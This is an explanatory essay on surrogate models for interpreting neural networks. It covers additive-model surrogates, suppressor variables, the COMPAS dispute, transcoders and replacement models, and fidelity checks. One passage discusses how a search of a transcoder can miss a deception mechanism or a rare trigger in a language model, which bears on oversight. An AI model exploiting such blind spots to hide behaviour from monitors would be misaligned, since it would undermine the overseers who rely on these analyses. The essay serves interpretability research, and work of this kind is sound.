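Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared nine ways of fitting a GAM on ten datasets. In one dataset, the task was to predict which of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. A variant of the EBM that updates the most useful feature at each step had an AUC of 0.745, and its curve for race was almost flat. A GAM built from smooth curves (splines) had an AUC of 0.743 and showed a strong effect of race. In the spline model, risk also rose steeply with length of stay, while a third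 GAM, with an AUC of 0.742, showed no effect for that feature.

Chang and colleagues then created data with known true curves by relabelling real records with the predictions of an already fitted GAM. Each method was best at recovering curves of its own kind. For blood pressure, the EBM produced sudden jumps where the true curve was smooth. A jump in a surrogate's curve may therefore come from how the surrogate builds curves rather than from the network. Chang and colleagues still recommend tree-based GAMs such as the EBM, partly because these can detect real jumps that smooth curves miss.

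A surrogate fitted to a network's output has an advantage over these models, because the output contains no noise. But correlation can still leave the ranking almost undetermined. Let x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and let the network output x₁. The surrogate

(1 − w)x₁ + wx₂

differs from the network by w(x₂ − x₁), so its mean squared error is w² × 2(1 − 0.99), or 0.02w². Its R² is at least 0.98 for any w between −1 and 1. At w = 0.5 the surrogate ranks the two features equally. At w = 1 it uses only the feature that the network ignores, and at w = −1 it gives that feature a strong negative effect.

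With enough data, an exact least-squares fit would find w = 0. An EBM stops before that point and tends to divide the effect between the two features, while other methods favour one feature or shrink the effects of both. An analyst who fits a single surrogate sees one value of w and cannot tell how easily it could have been different. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) describe several ways in which the data can fail to determine an additive model's curves, and they urge restraint in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

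A partial remedy is to fit many surrogates, with different methods, settings and samples of data, and report the range of ranks for each feature. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, recommend a similar check for surrogates of engineering and social simulations, because surrogates are usually chosen by accuracy alone and decisions may then rest on quirks of the algorithm. If the rankings disagree, at most one can be right, but agreement is weaker evidence because all additive surrogates miss the same interactions.

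In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) make use of the variety among similarly accurate models. They trained EBMs with 92 different settings on a year of bike rentals. Accuracy was comparable across the models, even though some left out the day of the week, the wind speed or both. A program then learned which model suited each user. Choosing by preference is reasonable when the chosen EBM will make the predictions, because any EBM's curves describe that EBM correctly. But a surrogate is meant to describe an existing network, and a user's preference doesn't affect whether that network uses the day of the week.

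### When a group matters more than any single feature

In the example with w, the surrogates assign different weights to x₁ and x₂, but the sum (1 − w)x₁ + wx₂ stays close to x₁ for every w in the range. The fit therefore determines the two features' joint contribution well, but poorly determines how much of it comes from each feature.

Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, propose a score for such joint contributions. For a group G of features, it is

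I(G) = average over the data of |sum of sⱼ(xⱼ) for all j in G|

An analyst can choose the groups after training, let them overlap, and compute the score without refitting. For a single feature, the score equals the EBM's default importance.

Splitting credit among near-duplicate features can change the ranking considerably. If five columns are near-copies of one measurement whose total contribution averages 1.0, an EBM gives each column about 0.2. A separate feature with a contribution of 0.5 then comes first in the usual chart, although the measurement matters twice as much. This is probably common in second-stage models because several deep features often carry similar information, like the three XNNTab features for young unmarried people.

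Bosschieter and colleagues applied the score to data on depression symptoms, with groups such as sleep, trauma and social support, and to data on deaths after hip replacement, where the group of interest was the social conditions in a patient's community. They conclude that groups give a more accurate picture than single features. This conclusion can't be checked against a known answer in real data, but the argument about shared credit does not depend on the case studies.

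A group of features can also matter less than its individual members. In one simulation, the outcome was 1 whenever x was greater than z, and z was always close to x. Both features had high scores, but the pair scored lower than either one alone because their contributions nearly cancelled out.

Group scores cannot show which feature in a group the network uses. This matters a great deal when one feature is an applicant's race and another is their postcode, though it may not matter much for the swallowing test and the feeding tube.

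### Features with weight but no signal

A model may also need a feature that contains no information about the outcome. Let y be the outcome and d a disturbance unrelated to it, both with variance 1, and suppose that

x₁ = y + d
x₂ = d

The formula x₁ − x₂ predicts y perfectly. Without x₂, the best linear prediction is x₁/2, with an R² of only 0.5. Yet x₂ alone is useless for predicting y. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove the disturbance from x₁.

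*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, however, so a model must use a patient's age to determine whether a reading is high. It therefore gives weight to age, a feature unrelated to the disease.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that someone who reads the weights, 1 and −1, as importance would conclude that the two features matter equally. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses a similar example to dispute the belief, which it attributes to Rudin among others, that linear models are easy to interpret. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) finds that permutation importance also gives credit to suppressors, so using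 that score instead of the weights does not help.

PatternGAM, a method from Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, replaces a feature's weight with a measure of association. For a GAM with curves sⱼ and a prediction ŷ on the log-odds scale, it computes

aⱼ = Cov(sⱼ(xⱼ), ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

In the example, the curves are x₁ and −x₂, and ŷ equals y. This gives a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, so the suppressor disappears from the ranking. Since the raw curves can have very different scales, PatternGAM also fits a separate logistic regression on each curve and multiplies the curve by its coefficient. A suppressor's coefficient is close to zero, which flattens its curve.

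Clark and colleagues found a suppressor in a GAM that uses hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database to predict death. They also found a feature that the GAM used in the opposite direction to its association with death, and another that predicted death by itself but was not used by the GAM.

### True to the model or true to the data

Whether the weight on a suppressor is an error depends on what the ranking is for. Clark and colleagues hold that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They point out that changing a suppressor will not change the real-world outcome, and that a scientist who investigates one as a possible cause will waste time. They add that an auditor might reject a sound model for using a variable that seems irrelevant.

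But the model does use the variable. If a nurse enters the wrong age, the predicted risk changes. If a lender's network uses age to interpret an applicant's savings, a regulator who asks about age discrimination needs to know that, and a ranking that puts age at zero would hide it. The weight on a suppressor is therefore correct for a surrogate that is meant to describe a network, but it shouldn't be read as evidence about the disease or the loan.

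This is the difference between being true to the model and being true to the data, a distinction that Hugh Chen, Joseph Janizek, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee drew in a 2020 paper. An unused copy of a useful feature, like the feeding tube in the first example of a misleading surrogate, is the reverse of a suppressor:

| Feature | Does the network rely on it? | Is it associated with the outcome? | Ranking true to the model | Ranking true to the data |
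|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | yes | no | high | zero |
| Unused copy | no | yes | zero | high |

In a linear model, the original version of this correction uses the covariance between the feature itself and the prediction. By that measure, the tube in the earlier example scores 98 per cent as high as the swallowing test, although the network does not use the tube.

SHAP users face the same choice when they decide how the unrevealed features should vary. KernelSHAP draws their values from the whole population regardless of the revealed ones, while SHAPR draws them from cases that resemble the one being explained on the revealed features. Suppose a network outputs x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. KernelSHAP gives x₂ no credit, because revealing it never changes the expected prediction. With SHAPR's approach, whichever feature is revealed first determines the output, so averaging over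 the possible orders gives each feature half the credit. This may explain part of SHAPR's error on the house price data, where Carmichael and Scheirer used the model's own terms as the ground truth.

A benchmark's results therefore depend on which kind of ground truth it uses. The tests in *EXACT* (2024) use generated images in which only certain pixels carry the signal, and they penalize methods for highlighting suppressors. A method that correctly reported a network's use of a suppressor would score badly. Carmichael and Scheirer object more generally to tests that build the answer into the data, because a network may perform well without using the features its designers had in mind.

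### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's 2016 analysis of the COMPAS risk score raises several of these problems. Reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County and fitted a logistic regression to predict who received a medium or high score. The inputs included age, sex, race, earlier offences and whether the person later reoffended. With the other inputs equal, Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score.

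Rudin's objection that this model had the wrong form rests on work with Caroline Wang and Beau Coker. They partly reconstructed COMPAS and found that the score does not seem to be linear in age, although its maker had said it was linear. After they subtracted a curve in age from the score, the remainder did not necessarily depend on race, except through age and criminal history.

Modeling age incorrectly can produce an apparent effect of race, as an invented example shows. Suppose a score is 4 points at age 20, 1 point at 40 and 0 at 60, regardless of race. In one racial group, half the people are 20, a quarter are 40 and a quarter are 60. In the other, a quarter are 20, half are 40 and a quarter are 60. A linear regression on age and group, fitted to equal numbers from each, has an R² of 0.92 and adds 0.24 points for the first group. This happens because the straight line underestimates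 scores at age 20, where the curve is steepest, and the first group has more people of that age. If the regression could fit any curve for age, the group effect would be exactly zero.

ProPublica's published regression used three age bands, which are less restrictive than a straight line but cannot follow a steep curve within a band. ProPublica's best-known finding does not depend on the regression or on how COMPAS computes its scores. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants.

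The reply also has limits. The age curve was a hypothesis, because the COMPAS formula is secret and most answers to its 137-question questionnaire are not public. The wording "does not necessarily depend on race" leaves open the possibility that the score does depend on race. In a rejoinder to commentators, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin and her colleagues add that the theory built into COMPAS could be wrong, since the relation between age and crime has changed greatly in many parts of the country.

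The two sides are also partly answering different questions. The questionnaire does not ask about race, so changing a defendant's race alone could not change the score. Nobody has established how far other answers stand in for race, and a regression on a few public columns cannot measure that. A more flexible surrogate would fix the age curve but might not settle the question about race. Chang and colleagues' GAMs disagreed about race on records from the same county, though they were predicting reoffending and not the score. Direct evidence would come from running COMPAS itself on altered answers, which outsiders cannot do.

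## Can a surrogate match the predictions and describe the wrong computation?

Running COMPAS on altered answers would mean giving it questionnaires that few real defendants have filled in. A fidelity score gives little information about such rare inputs, so a surrogate can score well and still fail when the inputs change. Even a surrogate that matches the network on every input can get the intermediate steps wrong, which matters to anyone who uses it to explain how the network works.

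### Inputs unlike the training data

Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for house prices lost more than half of its R² between middle and lowest incomes. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of failure in transformers, the networks behind language models. A transformer's attention layers let each position in a text draw information from earlier positions, selected by comparing a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for each earlier position (the key). Researchers often simplify these lists before trying to interpret them, and Friedman and colleagues checked whether the simplified network still behaved like the original.

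The first task used strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. The network had to predict the closing bracket that matched an opening one at least ten positions earlier. The trained networks were perfect on new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing, nearly perfect on new patterns, and right about 75 per cent of the time on deeper nesting.

One simplification kept only the main directions in which the keys and queries varied. With four dimensions left, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original on nearly all strings with familiar patterns. Its predictions diverged considerably on new patterns, which the original still got right. The simplified keys and queries seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or even depth, and lost finer details that the network needed for harder strings.

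Another simplification, which made each position draw only on the earlier position with the highest score, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original network except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so an analyst who relied on it would have overestimated the network's accuracy there.

The second task was predicting the next character of code. The networks learned from Java functions, and the simplified versions matched them better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for names that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention unit, which seems to find and copy such names, reduced agreement on them to 75 per cent in Java and as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. There was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

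Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes. The simplification may depend on data that lack the relevant cases, or it may keep the features that vary most and drop weaker ones that matter only in unusual cases. Adding unusual cases to the data would help with the first cause but not necessarily with the second. Their networks were small, and they simplified one component at a time. But their simplified copies kept most of the original network's weights, and a surrogate fitted from scratch is even less constrained to behave like the network on unfamiliar inputs.

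### One language model standing in for another

Companies often let outsiders use a language model without seeing inside it. Researchers then study an open model and hope their findings also hold for the closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (June 2026), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues measured how far such findings carry over. The stand-in models were not trained to copy their targets, so they are surrogates in a looser sense than the additive models discussed so far.

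The Meta team compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 yes/no questions, each about a short passage. They recorded each model's log-odds of answering yes to each question. They then ablated the input by removing one sentence of the prompt at a time, and recorded how much the log-odds changed. For each pair of models, they computed the squared correlation (r²) between the two models' predictions and between these changes.

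The median r² was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. Every pair agreed less on the effects than on the predictions. When Chlenski and colleagues removed single words instead, the median for predictions stayed at 0.72 and the median for effects fell to 0.17.

Part of this difference comes from how the correlation works. Two competent models both give high log-odds when the right answer is yes and low ones when it is no, which produces a high correlation even if they agree on nothing else. The effect of removing a sentence is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so this shared offset cancels out. Separating the questions by their right answer changes the picture:

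| Questions compared | Median r², predictions | Median r², effects of removing sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Right answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Right answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Yes, and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| No, and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The last two rows probably exaggerate the reversal. They include only questions on which both models lean the same way, and narrowing the range of predictions tends to lower their correlation. In the middle rows, which are a fairer comparison, the two kinds of agreement are about equal. These results therefore don't justify concluding that models agree on answers but disagree on reasons. The overall figure for predictions is high largely because both models tend to predict the correct answer.

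An auditor who saw two models attending to the same sentences would also learn almost nothing about which sentences changed the answer. In the open models, average attention scores, which measure how much a model draws on each part of the text, had a median r² of 0.90 between models. But one model's attention scores had an r² of only 0.002 with how much removing each sentence changed another model's answer.

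A stand-in can still be useful for some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, the prediction was right 82 per cent of the time. Picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63 per cent of the time, and picking at random would be right 29 per cent of the time. On the other two thirds, Qwen's prediction was right 47 per cent of the time. Selecting the questions where Qwen was most confident did not make its predictions more accurate.

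### Replacing a network's inner layers

In a transformer, attention layers alternate with layers that process each position separately, called MLP layers. An MLP layer contains thousands of units, or neurons, which are hard to interpret one by one. A transcoder is a readable substitute for one such layer. If x is the layer's input and y its output, the transcoder computes

a = ReLU(Wx + b), and then ŷ = Va

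where a is a long list of features and training makes ŷ as close to y as possible. A penalty, or a rule that keeps only the k largest entries, ensures that few features are active at once. The sparse autoencoder in XNNTab has a similar form, but it rebuilds its own input. A transcoder predicts the output of a computation from its input, so its features are supposed to stand for steps in that computation.

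In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer but can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing a language model's MLP layers with it gives a "replacement model". For a given prompt, researchers can then graph which features activated which others on the way to the next word. The cross-layer design makes the paths through these graphs much shorter. On one example, paths from prompt to output averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when every layer had its own transcoder.

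The replacement is far from exact. For an 18-layer model, the largest cross-layer transcoder had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The replacement model chose the same next word as the original on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so it left out the easiest words. Small errors accumulated across the layers.

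### Olah's toy model

Better reconstruction would not guarantee the right account. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, shows why with a very small example in an informal note of August 2025. The layer in Olah (2025), *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two ReLU units per number do this exactly:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each number in the training data is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovers the true units almost perfectly.

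Olah then makes one data point recur, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it makes up 5 per cent of the data. The transcoder now learns an extra feature,

ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

which responds to p and outputs p. Its features for the first three numbers also shift so that they stay silent on p. The original layer has no special treatment of p, so the transcoder has memorised something that the layer did not. It gains from this because the sparsity penalty charges for every active feature, and one feature can now do the work of three. More repetition and a stronger penalty both make such features more likely, and how much memorisation occurs depends on the product of the two.

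The transcoder's output at p is correct with or without the extra feature, so the fault appears only when the input changes. Take λ = 1 and b = 2, and suppose no other feature is active near p. At p the extra feature equals 1, and the first three outputs are (1, 1, 1). If x₂ then falls to 0.5, the true layer returns (1, 0.5, 1), but the transcoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The transcoder's first output depends on x₂, although the true layer computes that output from x₁ alone.

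Olah's proposed repair is to match slopes as well as outputs. The slopes of all outputs with respect to all inputs form a table called the Jacobian, J. For the first three numbers at p, the two tables are

| | True layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes of y₁ in x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Slopes of y₂ in x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Slopes of y₃ in x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

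Training adds a penalty for the squared difference between the tables. Building whole tables for a large layer would take a lot of computation, so the program multiplies both by a random list of numbers v and penalises the difference between the results. Averaged over many v, this gives the same penalty up to a constant. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature, but some of the remaining features were still slightly off.

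Olah points out that a transcoder can artificially improve its match by adding barely active features with large weights, which correct the slopes but do little else, and that a perfect match may not be desirable. If a real network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its slopes will contain small side effects that a readable account should leave out. Olah asks readers to treat the note as preliminary.

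A transcoder has to reproduce the correct output after every layer, which limits how much its computation can differ from the original network's. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder also has to reproduce every layer's output, but it is less constrained because it can use features from much earlier layers.

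### Several steps turned into one

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand to test whether a cross-layer transcoder would skip steps. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Its first layer has four units. One computes ReLU(a − b − 1) and another computes the same with a and b swapped, so exactly one of the two equals 1 when a and b differ. The other two compare c with d in the same way. The second layer adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

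With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them responded to the four input combinations for which the answer is true and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. Transcoders trained separately for each layer recovered the two steps of the actual computation.

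The penalty explains this preference. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues used, the penalty on a feature depends on its activation and on the combined length of all the vectors it writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the combined length is √9 = 3, whereas nine separate features, one per layer, would have lengths that add up to 9. A rule that limits only the number of active features would not penalize the extra writing. A feature that is already active in an early layer can therefore produce the output of later layers with a smaller penalty than separate features would add.

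Testing unfamiliar inputs may not reveal such a shortcut. We can write the one-step version by hand as the sum of four units,

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

with one unit for each choice of signs. This sum equals the original network's output on the 16 combinations and also for all inputs anywhere between −1 and 1. The two versions differ only if someone intervenes in the middle. With a and c at +1 and b and d at −1, both output 1. If the tester sets the four first-layer results to zero and leaves the inputs alone, the original outputs 0 and the one-step version still outputs 1. Exact agreement settles which inputs a network relies on, but not how it gets from them to its answer.

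The evidence from real language models is weaker, because nobody knows their true steps. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders used similar numbers in every layer. Lange and colleagues also studied how Gemma-2-2B completes a well-known software licence with the word "sell". Separate transcoders found features for lists of present-tense verbs. Weakening these features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching feature, and its graph suggested that the model had memorised the text. This is good evidence that the cross-layer account omits something the model uses, but Lange and colleagues acknowledge they cannot be sure which account of the licence is right.

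Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, found a similar pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Their transcoder could distribute 360 active features over 36 layers, an average of ten per layer. The third layer received 13.8 and the last received 0.9, even though early layers are easy to reproduce. They suggest this happens because early features can write to later layers efficiently. The pattern fits a transcoder that skips steps, but it also fits a network in which some early features really do persist.

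Several layers of a model often strengthen the same signal, and cross-layer transcoders are designed to represent this with a single feature, which can be clearer than a chain of near-copies. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which a model completes an analogy with Copenhagen. Separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into one layer. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph omitted this interaction, and Ameisen and colleagues say the graph would be unfaithful if the interaction also happens in the original model.

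### Transcoders compared with the original layers

If transcoders can add steps that the original network doesn't perform, one alternative is to simplify the original layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, 2026) did this by keeping only a layer's most active neurons, around 50 at a time, and setting the others to zero. This worked badly on its own. They then trained a single linear correction for the layer's output and compared the result with transcoders.

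Transcoders were much better at reproducing the layer's output, but the corrected neurons were better at preserving the model's next-word probabilities across several models. Some of what the transcoders reproduced was therefore irrelevant to the predictions. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction was trained partly to match those probabilities, whereas transcoders ordinarily learn only to reproduce the layer's output.

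Many transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons, and in the later layers these copies accounted for over half of all feature activity. Shabalin and Piotrowski then applied Olah's idea by comparing the slopes of transcoders with those of the original layers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction, the transcoders for Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. The neuron copies alone scored the same, while all the other features together scored only about 0.05. The 0.3 score is weaker evidence against the transcoders than it seems, since the layer's own most active neurons did not score much higher, but the near-zero score of the other features is hard to dismiss.

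The other features were also unstable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting points, about 9,800 of 32,000 features appeared in both runs, and 7,600 of those were neuron copies. With a million features, only 22,000 appeared in both. The network was the same each time, so a feature that depends on the random starting point is doubtful evidence about it.

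The neuron copies, by contrast, can identify real mechanisms. Earlier work traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. The transcoders contained copies of these neurons, and removing the copies' contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94 to 31 per cent. Transcoders also did better than neurons at some tasks. They had features for about three quarters of 1,500 common two-word phrases, while hardly any neurons responded specifically to one of these phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such features.

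Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested a transcoder against known answers. They trained a small language model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at once. The neurons are mostly readable, and a perfect transcoder would recover them. They then trained a transcoder with as many features as the layer has neurons, and with the same number active at once. Its reconstruction error was only 1 per cent. Yet when they matched each neuron's output vector with the closest one in the transcoder, the average cosine similarity was 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder reached only 0.47. The transcoder had recovered a good deal of the true structure, but far less than its low error suggested.

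### The case for replacement models

People who build replacement models have partial answers to these problems, one of which is to track what the transcoder misses. Ameisen and colleagues compute the difference between each layer's true output and its reconstruction on a given prompt, then add it back as a fixed term. They also freeze the attention patterns. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the graph shows how much of the output came from readable features and how much from the error terms.

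Tracking the error terms separately prevents the readable features from getting credit for everything, but it does not explain what those terms contain. The match is exact by construction, so it would hold even for a poor transcoder. It also holds for only one prompt and does not reliably show how the surrogate would behave on others.

The more important answer is to intervene on the original network. If feature A activates feature B in the graph, researchers can suppress A's direction in the original network and see whether B weakens. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence their graphs predicted and the effect of such ablations. They also disturbed both the corrected replacement and the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably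 over further layers. A link between neighbouring layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain through the network.

Many of the checks were also coarse. The researchers usually changed several related features together, checked only whether the effect went in the expected direction, and used the layer where the effect was largest. Such a check supports a broad claim about what a group of features does, but it may not distinguish a two-step route from a shortcut.

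Ameisen and colleagues use the graphs mainly to suggest hypotheses. A graph that covers only part of the computation may still point to a real mechanism, which someone can then confirm in the original model. Barez and colleagues estimate that an identified circuit, a set of components thought to produce a behaviour, typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in that behaviour. They also describe an explanation of how small networks learn certain algebraic operations, which researchers twice replaced with a more complete one. The earlier versions still gave later researchers something definite to test.

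### Why a missing mechanism proves little

Researchers can look for the effects of a surrogate's mechanism in the network, but they have nothing to intervene on when the surrogate shows no sign of a mechanism. The network could still have that mechanism in several ways.

The computation that produces a prediction may lie in the part of the network's activity that the surrogate fails to reproduce. The transcoder of Zhuo and colleagues leaves 27 per cent of the variance in layer outputs unexplained, a share large enough to include that computation. Unusual inputs make this problem worse. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled-letter request for malware, the model refused. Their graph consisted almost entirely of error terms at the scrambled words, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

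The surrogate may also lack the type of component that does the computation. The graphs take attention patterns as given. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model chose B because of a feature for text following the letter B. The graph did not show how the model knew that 1945 was the right answer, because that step depended on attention.

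Some mechanisms work by keeping a feature inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features switch off when the model recognises a name. The model may give a wrong answer about an unknown person because these features stayed off when they should have been on, but a graph of active features will not include them.

A mechanism may also be too rare to affect the fidelity score much. Suppose a network outputs x₁, which has variance 1, but adds 10 whenever a trigger is present, and the trigger occurs in one input in 10,000. The trigger's effect has a variance of about 0.01, so a surrogate that outputs x₁ and ignores the trigger has an R² of 0.99. In a random sample of 5,000 inputs, the trigger has a 61 per cent chance of never appearing, in which case the R² is exactly 1.

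Finally, as in the XOR example, the surrogate may produce the same output as the original model through a different computation. Barez and colleagues discuss this problem as proxy fidelity. They consider a team that finds no mechanism for deception in a transcoder and wants to declare the original model safe. The team can only say that it did not find the mechanism in the surrogate, which Barez and colleagues consider far from a useful guarantee. They recommend that teams report how much the analysis covered, for example by stating that no such circuit appeared among the components with the top 10 per cent of scores.

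## How can a surrogate be tested before anyone relies on it?

There is no standard test. *Unifying VXAI* covers 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorts their measures into 41 groups, but finds no agreed procedure. Many studies just show a few explanations that look reasonable. This is weak evidence, because a reader who sees an odd ranking cannot tell whether the surrogate is wrong or the network is odd. An analyst therefore has to compare the surrogate with the network. Six checks, run in order, should catch most known failures.

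An invented lender can serve as the example throughout. Its network estimates the risk that an applicant will default, using six yes/no facts coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no. They are whether the applicant has missed a payment, has high debt, has high monthly repayments, has made several recent credit applications, started their current work recently, and is self-employed. One applicant in five is self-employed, and each of the other answers is yes for half of the applicants. The facts are independent, except that debt and repayments match for 199 applicants in 200. In log-odds, the network computes

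f = −2 + missed + 0.6 debt + 0.2 applications + k × recent start

where k is 0.8 for the self-employed and −0.2 for employees. The lender refuses anyone above −0.9, a risk of about 29 per cent, which comes to 24 per cent of applicants.

The analyst cannot see this formula. She fits an EBM without pair terms to the network's log-odds for 30,000 past applicants and gets

g = −2 + missed + 0.3 debt + 0.3 repayments + 0.2 applications

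The EBM splits the effect of debt between two nearly identical columns. Its curves for a recent start and for self-employment are flat because the effects in the two groups cancel out on average.

### Fidelity on the cases that matter

The analyst should first measure fidelity on applicants she left out when fitting the surrogate, because a flexible surrogate can memorise individual cases. She should also measure it for each subgroup and for the applicants on whom the lender will use the surrogate, who here are the refused applicants, since only they receive reasons.

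| Held-out applicants | Typical gap in log-odds | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Employees | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Self-employed | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Refused | 0.37 | −0.01 |

The surrogate has a high overall R² of 0.90, but its error is four times as large for the self-employed as for employees. With the same cut-off, it would match the network's decision for 96 per cent of all applicants but only 81 per cent of the self-employed. The lender should not use the surrogate for a subgroup where it fails like this, however good the average is.

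The typical gap for refused applicants is no larger than elsewhere, but their scores are similar enough that predicting the same score for all of them would work just as well. The surrogate therefore cannot show why the network scores one refused applicant as riskier than another. It may still correctly identify what separates refused applicants from approved ones, which the later checks can test.

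### Better than what?

R² already compares the surrogate with a trivial predictor, the network's average output. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, turns this into a more general score that works with any reference predictor r:

skill = 1 − (mean of (g − f)²) / (mean of (r − f)²)

A surrogate has a skill of 1 if it matches the network exactly, 0 if it is no better than the reference, and less than 0 if it is worse. The lender's analyst could use a model whose only input is missed payments as the reference. That model has an R² of 0.64, and the full surrogate has a skill of 0.71 against it. A skill near zero would have meant that the other curves added almost nothing, so there would be no point in ranking them.

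Burger proposed the score for local surrogates such as LIME's. He trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and chose 50 inputs for which its predicted probability was close to 0.5. He generated 3,000 artificial inputs around each one, fitted a logistic regression to the network's decisions on them, and tested it on 4,500 more. The reference was the network's average probability over the 3,000 inputs.

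| Distance from the input | Share of test points | Mean squared gap | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The surrogates were least accurate close to the input they were meant to explain. Few test points fell there, so these errors barely affected the overall score. At the input itself, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. This was a hard test, because the inputs lay on the network's decision boundary and most of the artificial points were far from them relative to the data, which spanned only three or four units. But people who want an explanation are often close to a boundary too, such as a loan applicant who narrowly missed approval.

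Burger also checked whether the artificial inputs were possible. He used five numerical columns of the census data, including age, working hours and capital gains, and added random noise to real people's records. About 73 per cent of the results broke a physical constraint, usually because a capital gain or loss became negative. Most people have zeros in both the gain and loss columns, and random noise pushes each one below zero half the time, so at least one is negative in three cases out of four. Noise with the same correlations as the data did no better. Resampling from the 150 most similar real records produced no impossible values.

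A surrogate fitted using impossible inputs partly describes how the network treats people who cannot exist, although this does not make the surrogate wrong. The lender's analyst avoids this problem by fitting the surrogate to real applicants, but it can return when she starts changing their records.

### The same model fitted to the outcomes

For the third check, the analyst fits the same kind of simple model directly to the outcomes and compares its accuracy with the network's and the surrogate's. If this direct model is as accurate as the network, the lender can use it, as Rudin recommends, and needs no surrogate.

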